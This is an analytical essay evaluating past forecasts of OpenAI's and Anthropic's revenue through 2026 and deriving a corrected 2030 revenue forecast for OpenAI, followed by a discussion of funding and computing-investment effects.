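FutureSearch raised both the starting point and the growth rate just after an exceptional quarter. Its *What will OpenAI's annualized run-rate revenue (ARR) be at the end of* (2026) assumed a run rate of $63 billion to $68 billion by the end of 2026, but the run rate stayed at about $50 billion through November. To reach the forecast of $95 billion by the end of June, it would have to grow by 90% in seven months. If it stays flat, the log error will be −0.64, and FutureSearch, which was far too low in 2025, may turn out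 to have been far too high in 2026.

### Extending past growth

In October 2025, Epoch AI compared two models of how OpenAI's run rate had grown, one with a constant growth rate and one in which the rate changed. A statistical test that penalises extra complexity favoured the second. In that model, growth slowed at the end of 2023 from a factor of 13.8 a year to a factor of 3.2 (90% interval 3.0 to 3.4). Epoch AI predicted that the run rate would pass $20 billion by the end of 2025, and it did.

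Epoch AI did not publish the line any further ahead, but anyone can extend it from the $13 billion of August 2025:

| Date | Trend line | Reported run rate | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $21 billion | just over $20 billion | −0.05 |
| End of May 2026 | $34 billion | about $25 billion | −0.32 |
| End of September 2026 | $50 billion | about $50 billion | 0.00 |
| End of November 2026 | $61 billion | about $50 billion | −0.20 |

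The trend line would have looked poor in May, perfect in September and mediocre in November. The growth interval of 3.0 to 3.4 implies $56 billion to $66 billion for November, and the actual figure fell outside that range. Such an interval reflects noise in past data but not the chance that growth will change. OpenAI's managers apparently expected about $62 billion for November, almost exactly what the trend line gives.

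The method did much worse on Anthropic. By February 2026, Epoch AI had fitted a trend line to each company's revenue, with OpenAI's multiplying by 3.4 a year and Anthropic's by 10. The lines crossed in August 2026 at about $43 billion. OpenAI's run rate that month was just over $40 billion, close to its line. Anthropic's had already reached $65 billion by the end of July, a log error of +0.41. Gross booking of partner sales explains at most a quarter of that error. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI by about May, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*.

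Anthropic's trend line had fitted the past data almost perfectly. Epoch AI also found some evidence that the company's growth had slowed to a factor of 7 a year since July 2025, and the statistical test gave moderate support to the model with this slowdown. That model moved the predicted crossing to December 2026, which was further from the actual date.

Anthropic's own managers did worse still, and an outsider who simply extended the past trend would have been more accurate. According to investor reporting cited by Epoch AI, the managers projected growth by a factor of 4 or less in 2026. If they meant the run rate, they expected at most $36 billion by the end of the year. The run rate had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, a log error of at least +0.81. If they meant recognised revenue, the error is about +1.0.

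The two companies' combined growth has not been steady either. You and Bye calculate that the combined run rate grew by a factor of 3.1 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025, then at an annualized factor of 7.5 from the start of 2026 to August, when it reached $105 billion. Extending each year's pace into the next would have produced forecasts that were too low, with errors of +0.40 for the end of 2025 and +0.29 for August 2026. Extending the August pace to the end of October would have produced a forecast of about $160 billion, which was too high. The actual figure was about $131 billion, an error of −0.20. You and Bye made no forecast of their own that could be scored.

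### The revenue path in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates AI research and soon builds superhuman systems. In a supplement, *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) assumed that the leading developer would have revenue of $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027, with computing costs of $16 billion, $40 billion and $100 billion. He started from OpenAI's growth between 2023 and 2024 and assumed it would slow gradually, expecting agents to attract customers who would pay high prices.

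OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion gives a log error of −0.07. For 2026, the error is +0.11 if Anthropic counts as the leader, at a cautious estimate of $50 billion, and −0.25 if OpenAI does, at an estimated $35.2 billion. Either way, few forecasts made so early have come as close.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the scenario with events. OpenAI's revenue run rate at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, but across all the quantities checked, progress ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Dean had written that his revenue figures depended heavily on the scenario's rapid technical progress. Revenue kept up even though that progress did not, so his forecast was accurate partly for the wrong reason, and its accuracy is weak evidence about whether the rest of the scenario will come true.

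The scenario's run rate for the end of 2026 was $55 billion. Anthropic was already well above that in October, and OpenAI was 9% below it in November. Traders on Manifold's play-money market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026* had put a 70% chance on the $45 billion revenue figure by March.

### Surveys and prediction markets

The largest test of outside forecasters is a survey that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Of its 421 respondents, 317 forecast the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion and the actual figure was $30.4 billion, a log error of +0.64, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

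The respondents were hardly sceptical about AI, since half expected machines that could outperform people at every task by 2030, and their median forecasts of AI test scores were mostly close to the actual results. They may have misread the question as asking for the full year's revenue, because $16 billion is near what the companies earned that year. But of the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year.

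An outdated starting point explains about half the error. The organisers told respondents that the three companies' combined run rate was $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The true run rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and that gap accounts for +0.31 of the error. The other +0.33 came from underestimating growth. The median answer implied growth by a factor of 3.4, but the actual factor was about 4.8.

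The survey materials also gave respondents OpenAI's own projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025, with a note that the run rate at the end of the year would be higher (AI Digest, *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, 2025). Smooth growth from $3.7 billion would have put that run rate at about $19.5 billion, more than the median respondent expected from all three companies together. Accepting OpenAI's projection and assuming no growth at the other two companies would have reduced the error from +0.64 to about +0.39.

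Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third overall in the survey, forecast $17 billion. She wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had "completely bombed" this question. Her median for December 2026 is $110 billion, with a 60% range of $60 billion to $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $131 billion by the end of October, which is within her range and 19% above her median.

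Prediction markets drew far fewer people. In February 2025, nine forecasters answered the same question on Metaculus, *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2025). Their median was $18.2 billion (+0.51), and the result was above their middle half of $13.8 billion to $26.2 billion. Metaculus had opened an earlier version of the question in December 2024. By mid-August 2025, its 13 forecasters had reached $29.9 billion, which was almost exactly right, but less than five months remained by then.

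In Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B* (2025), 141 forecasters gave a 54% chance in autumn 2025 that one of the three would reach that revenue in 2027. The growth record of other large companies suggested a far lower chance, but OpenAI's own trend suggested a higher one. If its revenue kept growing 3.2-fold a year from 2025, it would reach about $134 billion in 2027. To reach $100 billion that year, Anthropic would now need its revenue to average only 23% above its October run rate.

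### Analysts and industry insiders

People who work in AI were no better at forecasting AI revenue than the public. At a San Francisco conference in late 2025, more than 300 attendees, mostly founders and investors, answered an anonymous survey. Heath's *What insiders anonymously think about the AI race* reports that their median forecast for OpenAI's run rate at the end of 2026 was $30 billion. They expected growth of about 50%, while OpenAI was planning to more than double its revenue. A month before the end of 2026, the run rate was $50 billion, a log error of +0.51.

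In February 2026, analysts writing for SiliconANGLE (2026) expected OpenAI's revenue that year to be nearly $40 billion and Anthropic's to be $15 billion to $20 billion. Their forecast was somewhat too high for OpenAI and too low for Anthropic by a factor of about three.

Some outsiders who sound sceptical aren't sceptical about revenue. Fortune (2026) reported that the bank HSBC projected a $207 billion funding shortfall at OpenAI by 2030, but also revenue of up to $213 billion. That revenue figure is slightly more than OpenAI had projected a few months earlier, though a quarter less than its latest projection of $284 billion.

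Forecasts for the whole market are harder to use. Gartner (2026), a research firm, expected spending on AI models and platforms to reach $64 billion in 2026, yet OpenAI and Anthropic alone are on course for about $85 billion in revenue. Gartner must be counting a narrower set of products, so its forecast cannot be checked against the developers' revenue.

### Companies, trend lines and outsiders compared

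The table compares the main forecasts. Horizons are measured to the middle of the period for annual revenue and to the date itself for run rates. Forecasts of annual revenue look somewhat more accurate because a mistake about growth affects the year's revenue less than the year-end run rate. The 2026 results are estimates or the latest reported figures.

| Horizon | Forecaster and quantity | Forecast | Result | Log error |
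|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to six months | OpenAI: its 2026 revenue | $30 billion | $35 billion | +0.16 |
| | SiliconANGLE: OpenAI's 2026 revenue | $40 billion | $35 billion | −0.13 |
| | SiliconANGLE: Anthropic's 2026 revenue | $15 billion to $20 billion | $50 billion | about +1.06 |
| | Epoch AI trend: OpenAI's run rate, August 2026 | $43 billion | just over $40 billion | −0.07 |
| | Epoch AI trend: Anthropic's run rate, August 2026 | $43 billion | $65 billion | +0.41 |
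| Nine to fifteen months | OpenAI: its 2025 revenue | $11.6 billion | $13.07 billion | +0.12 |
| | OpenAI: its 2026 revenue | $29.4 billion | $35 billion | +0.18 |
| | Anthropic: its growth in 2026 | factor of 4 or less | factor of 9 or more | at least +0.81 |
| | Epoch AI trend, extended: OpenAI's run rate, November 2026 | $61 billion | $50 billion | −0.20 |
| | Dean: leading developer's 2026 revenue | $45 billion | $35 billion or $50 billion | −0.25 or +0.11 |
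| | AI Digest survey, 317 people: three developers' run rate, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | +0.64 |
| | Metaculus, 9 people: the same | $18.2 billion | $30.4 billion | +0.51 |
| | Heath, over 300 people: OpenAI's run rate, end of 2026 | $30 billion | $50 billion | +0.51 |
| Two years | FutureSearch: OpenAI's run rate, mid-2027 | $39 billion | not yet due | – |

The companies and the groups of outsiders forecast too little revenue. Trend lines overestimated OpenAI's revenue and underestimated Anthropic's. In the table, only Dean's forecast came close to Anthropic's actual revenue, though Dean was not forecasting Anthropic in particular.

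The sample cannot be used to rank the forecasters. It covers two companies over two years of a boom, and the survey and Metaculus scores all depend on one result. The 317 survey answers are also far from independent, because every respondent saw the same outdated figures. About 58% of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the result, which suggests overconfidence, but a single surprising year could produce that even among well-calibrated forecasters. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second survey, which the organisers can score after the end of 2026.

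For both 2025 and 2026, OpenAI's projection was too low and an extension of its past growth was too high, so an average of the two would have come close. For 2026, the geometric mean of OpenAI's $30 billion projection and the $42 billion from the trend is $35.5 billion, within 1% of the estimated result. For 2025, the same calculation, using growth from 2023 to 2024 as the trend, gives $12.6 billion, 4% below the actual figure. Nobody is known to have published either average in advance, and two close matches found in hindsight are weak evidence that the method will keep working.

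## Working out a corrected forecast

OpenAI has projected $200 billion in revenue for 2030. Correcting that figure for the track record of similar forecasts gives a median of about $139 billion, with an 80% range of about $35 billion to $540 billion. OpenAI has about a 37% chance of reaching its projection. Several of the inputs are assumptions, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the calculation. For scale, You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI industry was approaching revenue of $200 billion a year in August 2026.

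### The growth still needed

Mauboussin and Callahan judged the projection by the growth it required from 2025, which was 72.7% a year. That rate is out of date because OpenAI has since covered part of the distance. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, as Forlini reported. Revenue for a calendar year is close to the run rate in the middle of that year, and the middle of 2030 is about 3.6 years after November 2026. The growth still needed is

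ln(200 ÷ 50) ÷ 3.6 = 0.385 a year,

which is 47% a year, since e^0.385 = 1.47. For OpenAI's newer projection of $284 billion, the same calculation gives 0.48, or 62% a year.

The starting point and the target must follow the same accounting method. OpenAI presumably used its usual method for its projections. September's news reports gave a run rate of $70 billion, which Mills traced to Anthropic's method. Starting from that figure would make it seem that OpenAI needed to grow only 34% a year.

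The growth rate OpenAI needs to reach $200 billion in revenue in 2030 depends heavily on its 2027 revenue. OpenAI expects about $105 billion that year, according to 杨. If it reaches that figure, it will need to grow 24% a year for the next three years. If 2027 revenue is $70 billion, which would still be twice the 2026 figure, it will need to grow 42% a year.

### Correcting the projection for past errors

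Part of the log error of the $200 billion projection for 2030 is already known. The plan behind it projected revenue of about $30 billion in 2026 and about $60 billion in 2027. On a smooth path between the two, the run rate would have been about $40 billion at the end of November 2026. The actual run rate was $50 billion, so the known part of the error is ln(50 ÷ 40) = +0.22.

For the remaining 3.6 years, assume that growth falls short of the plan by 0.2 a year in logarithms. This is about the average for the two industries that IESE Insight compared, retail and biotechnology, where forecasts became more optimistic by 0.14 and 0.25 for each year added to the horizon. The unknown part is then −0.2 × 3.6 = −0.72, and the total is −0.50. The corrected median is

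$200 billion × e^−0.50 = $121 billion.

The range also depends on the spread of forecast errors, which was about 0.46 for revenue forecasts one year ahead in the larger sample that Collewaert and colleagues studied. If errors in different years are independent (another assumption), the spread grows with the square root of time, to 0.46 × √3.6 = 0.87. In a normal distribution, 80% of outcomes lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the median, so the range extends by a factor of e^(1.28 × 0.87), or about 3.1, in each direction, from $40 billion to $370 billion.

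This spread may be too wide because the forecasts came from young companies in a handful of European countries, according to Vlerick Business School's *Founders are more cautious in their financial forecasts for investors than non-founders*, and a company with billions in sales should make smaller errors. It may also be too narrow because errors in successive years are probably not independent. *A Quantitative Analysis of Distortions in Managerial Forecasts* (Ma, Ropele and colleagues, 2020) matched a Bank of Italy survey of managers with their firms' accounts and found that a firm's forecast errors tend to repeat in the same direction, which is what happens when managers react too little to news. Such errors accumulate instead of cancelling. We assume that the two effects offset each other.

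The shortfall of 0.2 a year may be too small for OpenAI. Companies in *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* met only one of their ten three-year projections. If the spread grows with time as above, that success rate implies a shortfall of about 0.34 a year, which lowers the median for OpenAI to $73 billion. Ten projections are too few to establish the right shortfall, but the difference shows how much the forecast depends on it.

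Another weakness is that a company can raise the corrected forecast by raising its own projection. OpenAI's February 2026 plan also put revenue at about $30 billion in 2026 and $62 billion in 2027, so the known and unknown parts hardly change when it replaces the older projection. But the corrected median rises from $121 billion to about $170 billion, only because the company raised its number for 2030. Companies know that investors like high numbers. One investor told Collewaert and colleagues, "the more ambitious they are, the more I like it." A forecaster therefore needs a second estimate that doesn't use the company's projection.

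### Growth that slows over time

The second estimate starts from the current run rate and lets growth fade. If growth starts at a logarithmic rate g a year, and the company keeps a share k of that rate with each year that passes, the run rate after t years is

$50 billion × exp[g × (1 − k^t) ÷ (−ln k)].

In a sketch by You and Bye, growth might slow as the business matures, from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50% and then to 20% to 30%. The natural logarithms of those growth factors are about 1.10, 0.69, 0.41 and 0.22, taking 25% for the last. Each is roughly 0.6 of the one before, so we assume that k is 0.6.

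The starting rate is harder to choose. OpenAI's run rate grew from just over $20 billion at the end of 2025 to about $50 billion eleven months later, a rate of about 1.0 a year, but in the last two of those months it did not grow at all. Assume a starting rate of 0.7. The formula then gives

$50 billion × e^1.15 = $158 billion.

On this path, the run rate grows by 73% in the first year, and growth slows to about 12% a year by the middle of 2030. That is slower than You and Bye's sequence, which starts with a doubling in the first year and would bring OpenAI to about $214 billion if applied literally from November 2026. Two flat months are a reason to expect less than a doubling in the first year, but they are not much evidence about growth in 2029.

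The next table shows the estimate for 2030, in billions of dollars, under other assumptions.

| Share of the growth rate kept each year | Starting rate 0.4 | Starting rate 0.7 | Starting rate 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 76 | 104 | 143 |
| 50% | 85 | 126 | 188 |
| 60% | 97 | 158 | 259 |
| 70% | 112 | 207 | 380 |
| 80% | 135 | 283 | 594 |

With a starting growth rate of 0.7, OpenAI reaches $200 billion if it keeps 70% of its growth rate each year and falls far short if it keeps 50%. Two months of flat sales are too little data to measure the share it will keep. The company's past does not determine that share either, because growth at AI developers has not faded smoothly. If a new ability sets off another burst of adoption before 2030, growth will speed up again, which the formula does not allow for. Otherwise, OpenAI may keep less than 60% of its growth rate each year.

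The spread can be estimated from the errors of earlier trend lines. Epoch AI's lines missed OpenAI's run rate by −0.20 and Anthropic's by +0.41, a typical miss of about 0.32. Treating both as one-year errors (an assumption, since Anthropic's line was only about six months old) gives a spread of 0.32 × √3.6, or about 0.6, and an 80% range of $73 billion to $341 billion.

### Combining and widening

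Neither method has a long enough record with AI developers to justify giving it more weight, so we weight them equally. The geometric mean of $121 billion and $158 billion is $139 billion.

Averaging does not make the range narrower here. If two people measure the same table and their errors are independent, the average of their measurements is more accurate than either. But both estimates of OpenAI's revenue are exposed to the same unknown future, so a recession or a rival's better model would make both of them wrong together. The safer calculation averages the two variances and adds a little for the disagreement between the medians:

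√[(0.87² + 0.60²) ÷ 2 + 0.13²] = 0.76.

That range is still too narrow if forecasters of AI revenue are as overconfident as the small-business managers, whose ranges needed to be 1.4 to 2 times as wide. A factor of 1.4, the low end, is a reasonable assumption because part of the spread already comes from measured errors rather than anyone's confidence. A lower factor would be hard to defend because the measured errors for AI come from two companies in one boom, which makes them little more than a single observation.

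| Estimate for 2030 | Median | Spread | 80% range | Chance of at least $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's projection, corrected | $121 billion | 0.87 | $40 billion to $370 billion | 28% |
| Growth that slows | $158 billion | 0.60 | $73 billion to $341 billion | 35% |
| Both combined | $139 billion | 0.76 | $52 billion to $367 billion | 31% |
| Combined and widened | $139 billion | 1.06 | $35 billion to $540 billion | 37% |

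Widening the range to reflect greater uncertainty raised the chance of success from 31% to 37%, because a wider distribution puts more probability beyond any target above the median. It also raised the chance that OpenAI's revenue in 2030 will be below its current run rate, from 9% to 17%. The chance of reaching $284 billion is about 25%.

Dependence between developers matters even more to a company that sells computing capacity to both. Suppose the company has a well-calibrated 80% range for each developer, with a 10% chance that the outcome falls below it. If the outcomes were independent, both would fall below their ranges about 1% of the time. Assuming a correlation of 0.6, this happens about 4% of the time, which is when the supplier most needs one customer to make up for the other.

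### How far the prior decides the answer

No company in Mauboussin and Callahan's data grew as fast as OpenAI's projection required, so a chance of 37% may look far too high. Bayes' theorem shows what somebody must believe to accept it. The rule is easiest to apply to odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20%, for example, is odds of 1 to 4. In this form the rule is

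odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if OpenAI will reach $200 billion with how probable it is if OpenAI will miss.

The starting point is the end of 2025. Since then, OpenAI's annual revenue has grown by a factor of about 2.7. Suppose 40% of companies that reach such a target have a year like that along the way, compared with 2% of companies that miss it, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20. OpenAI's run rate later stopped growing for two months. If such a pause is half as likely at a company that will reach the target as at one that will miss it, its likelihood ratio is 0.5. Multiplying the two ratios gives a combined ratio of 10.

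| Probability at the end of 2025 | Odds before | Odds after | Probability in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 10 to 999 | 1% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 10 to 9 | 53% |

People who agree on all the evidence can therefore still disagree by a factor of fifty about OpenAI's prospects. Each of these priors has some support. Mauboussin and Callahan's record of all large US companies supports a prior of less than 0.1%, and the upper limit for software companies alone was close to 1%. Four companies went from under $1 billion in revenue to over $10 billion in three years. None of them then grew as fast as AI developers plan to, but Laplace's rule still gives a prior of one in six.

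The prior and the likelihood ratio should come from the same reference class, though, and this narrows the disagreement. Among all large companies, growing by a factor of 2.7 in a year is extraordinary, and 2% is far too high an estimate of how often companies that miss their forecasts do it. If the rate is one in a thousand instead, the first ratio becomes 400, the two ratios together become 200, and a prior of 0.1% rises to 17% rather than 1%. Somebody who uses fast-growing companies as the class can start from a higher prior but must treat one more year of fast growth as weaker evidence. It would be a mistake to mix the classes, for example by taking the low prior from steelmakers and supermarkets and the weak evidence from AI developers.

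With a likelihood ratio of 10, a 37% chance in December 2026 corresponds to a prior of about 5% at the end of 2025. That is fifty times what the record of all large companies supports, and about a third of what Laplace's rule gives for the four fast growers. I think this prior is defensible but generous. A prior of 1% would put OpenAI's chance at 9% and make the median correspondingly lower.

### The same method in early 2025

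A method that fails on past cases deserves little trust for 2030. Anthropic is the hardest available test because its run rate grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to about $81 billion by the end of October 2026.

A forecaster applying the slowing-growth formula to Anthropic at the start of 2025 could have assumed that its revenue had been growing tenfold a year, the rate Epoch AI later fitted, and that the company would keep 60% of its growth rate each year. The spread would be the start-up figure of 0.46 a year, widened by 1.4. OpenAI provides a second test. Subtracting Anthropic's $1 billion from the combined run rate in You and Bye's chart leaves about $5.5 billion for OpenAI at the start of 2025, after a year in which its revenue tripled.

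| | Anthropic, end of October 2026 | OpenAI, end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | $15 billion | $21 billion |
| 80% range | $5 billion to $47 billion | $7 billion to $66 billion |
| Actual run rate | $81 billion | about $50 billion |
| Log error | +1.66 | +0.86 |

The method fails badly on Anthropic. The actual result was more than five times the median forecast, and the forecaster would have given a result that high about a one-in-35 chance. The 80% range would have included the actual result only if it had been about 2.1 times as wide as the start-up data suggest, running from $3 billion to $81 billion. Such a wide range would have been little help to a cloud provider deciding how many data centres to build for Anthropic.

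The assumption that growth would fade caused most of the error. Extending tenfold annual growth without a slowdown would have given about $68 billion, an error of only +0.18. But almost nobody planning a budget in early 2025 would have relied on a company growing 68-fold in less than two years, and a forecaster who routinely assumed such growth would be badly wrong about nearly every other company.

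Correcting the company's own projection would not have helped either, because start-up studies are a guide to companies whose managers exaggerate, and Anthropic's managers had been too cautious. They expected a run rate of at most about $36 billion at the end of 2026. Taking off a typical start-up exaggeration of 0.2 lowers that to about $29 billion and increases an already large error.

OpenAI's result falls inside its range, but it too is far above the median. These two errors in the same direction aren't a good reason to raise the forecast for 2030, because both companies were included in the test for having grown. Applying the method to developers that stayed small might well have produced errors in the other direction. The test is also slightly unfair to a forecaster in 2025, because You and Bye didn't describe the slowdown until August 2026.

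It is better to distrust the width of the range. Multiplying the spread by 2 instead of 1.4 would nearly have covered Anthropic's result, but it widens the range for OpenAI in 2030 to between $20 billion and $970 billion, which is probably too wide to guide any decision. A factor of 1.4 gives a more useful range but would miss another case like Anthropic's.

### Updating each quarter

OpenAI's revenue for the fourth quarter of 2026 will be a very weak test of its forecast, because the company expects nearly $13 billion, according to 杨, and a flat run rate of $50 billion would produce $12.5 billion. The run rate is a better test. *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report from October that OpenAI expected a run rate of $70 billion by the end of the year. To reach that from $50 billion, the run rate would have to grow 40% in December alone.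 If it stays flat, the forecast's log error will be −0.34.

The possible paths separate quickly during 2027. The table compares the slowing-growth estimate with a smooth path to OpenAI's expected revenue of $105 billion, assuming the run rate on the second path is still $50 billion at the start of the year.

| End of | Run rate if growth slows as assumed | Run rate on the path to $105 billion |
|---|---|---|
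| March 2027 | $62 billion | $70 billion |
| June 2027 | $71 billion | $97 billion |
| September 2027 | $80 billion | $136 billion |
| December 2027 | $90 billion | $190 billion |

Revenue on the first path totals about $71 billion over the year. By June the log difference between the two paths is already 0.31, which is too large to be explained by a change of accounting period or a late payment.

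A surprise should change both the level and the growth rate in the forecast. If the run rate is still $50 billion at the end of March, instead of $62 billion, restarting the formula from the lower level with the same growth assumptions cuts the estimate for 2030 from $158 billion to $128 billion. Halving the growth rate as well cuts it to $80 billion. Ma and colleagues found that errors tend to repeat, so a miss this quarter makes another more likely, which is a reason to adjust the growth rate at least partly. Their sample represents the Italian economy, so we can't use it to determine how large the adjustment should be for an AI developer.

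The opposite mistake is to put too much weight on one quarter, as FutureSearch may have done when it raised its forecasts after OpenAI's excellent third quarter. Mauboussin and Callahan draw on the Good Judgment Project, a team in a US intelligence forecasting tournament that identified about 2% of its participants as consistently exceptional. Those forecasters changed their estimates often and by small amounts, in proportion to the weight of the evidence, though they rarely worked through Bayes' theorem formally.

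Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. A strong quarter produces a revenue figure, a higher run rate, several news stories and perhaps a new company projection, all based on the same sales. A forecaster using likelihood ratios should multiply by one ratio for the quarter rather than one for each item. If an item is only partly new, its ratio should account for what was already known.

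The range should also narrow as 2030 approaches. With 2.6 years left, the same assumptions give a spread of 1.06 × √(2.6 ÷ 3.6) = 0.90. With one year left, the spread is 0.56. If results keep falling in the outer parts of the range, the assumed spread was too small and the forecaster should stop narrowing the range.

### Judging someone else's corrected forecast

A corrected forecast can mislead as easily as a company's projection, because the arithmetic looks objective while the result depends mostly on the assumptions. A quick check is to find the assumption that changes the result most and try another plausible value. In the OpenAI example, raising the share of growth kept each year from 60% to 70% adds $49 billion to the second estimate, while raising the assumed shortfall from 0.2 to 0.25 a year lowers the first by only about $20 billion. The share of growth kept therefore needs more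 justification than the shortfall.

The choice of reference class needs the same attention. If someone picks AI developers as the class because they have grown so fast, and then raises the probability again because OpenAI has grown fast, they count that growth twice. A sceptic can instead leave the growth out, by starting from the record of all large companies and then dismissing OpenAI's growth as normal for a young industry.

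The lower end of the range is also worth checking. A forecast that gives almost no chance that 2030 revenue will be below today's level rules out a decline like those at Gilead and Cheniere, whose sales fell within two years of more than doubling. The upper end should be checked against Anthropic's growth, and a forecaster whose method would have missed it should say by how much.

Nobody can check a forecast range for 2030 until early 2031. Forecasters who want others to rely on their work should also publish the revenue they expect in 2027, with a range, because anyone can check that forecast in early 2028.

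## What a shortfall or overshoot does to computing investment and the race

A missed revenue projection affects the race between AI developers only if it changes how much computing power they can buy. By early December, OpenAI's miss in late 2026 had not clearly changed how much it could buy. The company had trouble raising $20 billion, but it reportedly still had $130 billion, and investors had just given Anthropic about four times what OpenAI was asking for. If every developer fell short at once, investors would have no rival to fund instead. Research from 2025 suggests that slower growth in computing power could then delay some AI capabilities by years.

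### Where a miss enters the loop

The feedback loop that You and Bye describe, from revenue to computing to better models and back to revenue, also depends on outside capital. Investors provide it partly because of current revenue and partly because they expect more later.

A shortfall therefore affects the loop through cash and, more strongly, through what investors expect for later years. If OpenAI's run rate stayed $12 billion below its managers' expectations for a year, the company would save some of the cost of running its models. At its 2025 costs, it would end the year with about $5 billion less cash than planned. An investor who values OpenAI at a fixed multiple of its run rate would value the whole company about 20% lower.

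A lower share price by itself does little harm to the computing budget. Selling $20 billion of new shares dilutes the existing owners by about 1.6% at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and by 2% at $1 trillion. The harm comes when investors will not buy at any price the company accepts, or when lenders demand much more interest.

Even then, the effect comes late. Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months before it can use it, so a shortfall in December 2026 would mostly change the computing available from the end of 2027. Until then, weak sales can speed up research, because a developer can train models on capacity it had reserved for customers. Strong sales can slow research. In 2025, demand for ChatGPT and API access exceeded OpenAI's expectations, and the company had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice, according to The Decoder. Its adjusted gross margin that year was 33%, against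 a target of 46%.

If a developer eventually has to cut computing spending, it can cut the most from research and training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $6 billion on computing in 2024, of which only $1.8 billion went on running models for users. In its forecasts from early 2026, OpenAI similarly planned to spend nearly $440 billion of a total $665 billion on training. If OpenAI cut that total by 20% but kept all the computing that serves customers, it would have to cut training by about 30%.

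### OpenAI's funding in late 2026

OpenAI's difficulties with investors began before the press reported its flat run rate. On 2 November, *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) described OpenAI as already falling short in its fundraising. A month later, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its round from $30 billion to $20 billion and lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion (recounted in Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*). The *Wall Street Journal* published its story about the missed target on 3 December, so that story cannot have caused the cut, but investors considering the round may have seen the sales figures earlier.

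They also had reasons to hesitate that were unrelated to revenue. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was larger than all of Anthropic's operating losses since its founding, according to Dina, who relayed the Financial Times' reporting. OpenAI's target valuation was only 11% below Anthropic's market value at the time. "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another," said an investor in both companies, presumably meaning that OpenAI was too expensive.

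Borrowing is a poor substitute for selling shares, because OpenAI has no rating from the major credit agencies and lenders charge it more. Two investors thought OpenAI might have to go public at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless market sentiment improved quickly.

None of this forces OpenAI to cut its computing in 2027. A source familiar with its finances told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, and the company burns $40 billion in 2027 and about $64 billion a year after that, the money lasts into 2029. At that rate, the $20 billion round would pay for less than four months of 2028. But if revenue is flat in 2027, OpenAI would burn between $64 billion and $95 billion that year and could run out of money in 2028.

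OpenAI's suppliers may feel the effects sooner. Partners finance much of the construction of OpenAI's data centres (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). On 4 December, the day after the report, shares in CoreWeave, which rents computing capacity to OpenAI, fell 12%. A falling share price makes it more expensive for CoreWeave to fund its next data centre by issuing shares, though it doesn't reduce the company's cash.

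Epoch AI raised this concern in October 2025, when it estimated that OpenAI's deals with the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom implied about $1.3 trillion of spending within a decade. Suppliers and investors have to earn their money back fast enough to cover the debt behind such investments, and several earlier technology booms turned into busts when revenue arrived too slowly. Epoch AI also described a mild outcome, in which OpenAI reaches only $50 billion of revenue in 2028, slows its construction and otherwise stays healthy. Nobody knows how large a revenue shortfall the financing could absorb.

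### Telling OpenAI's effect from Nvidia's

The fall in share prices on 4 December is weak evidence about OpenAI because Nvidia had its own problems at the time. The news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts, and Reuters had reported in November that the SEC was examining possible accounting problems there. On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced hostile questions at a Senate hearing.

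Deutscher reports that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom each fell by about 8% and Intel by 7%. Three companies that rent out computing capacity fell further, with CoreWeave down 12% and Nebius and Iren each down 11%. OpenAI's miss could have caused the extra three or four percentage points. But companies that rent out chips tend to be younger and riskier than companies that design them, so bad news about Nvidia might also hit them harder.

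South Korea's Kospi index fell 5.2% and Japan's Nikkei 2.7%, according to Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026), which quotes the Guardian. Chris Beauchamp, an analyst at the trading platform IG, blamed both OpenAI's sales and Huang's testimony, so the falls don't show how much effect OpenAI's sales had on their own.

Anthropic's shares are more informative. Forlini reported that they were roughly flat about an hour before the close, and Deutscher reported that they closed up 4%. If investors had thought demand for AI was weakening everywhere, Anthropic's shares should have fallen too. Deutscher suggests that investors may have seen OpenAI's smaller funding round as good for its rival. That is plausible, but the evidence is one day's trading in a stock that had been listed for two weeks.

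### Capital stayed in the field

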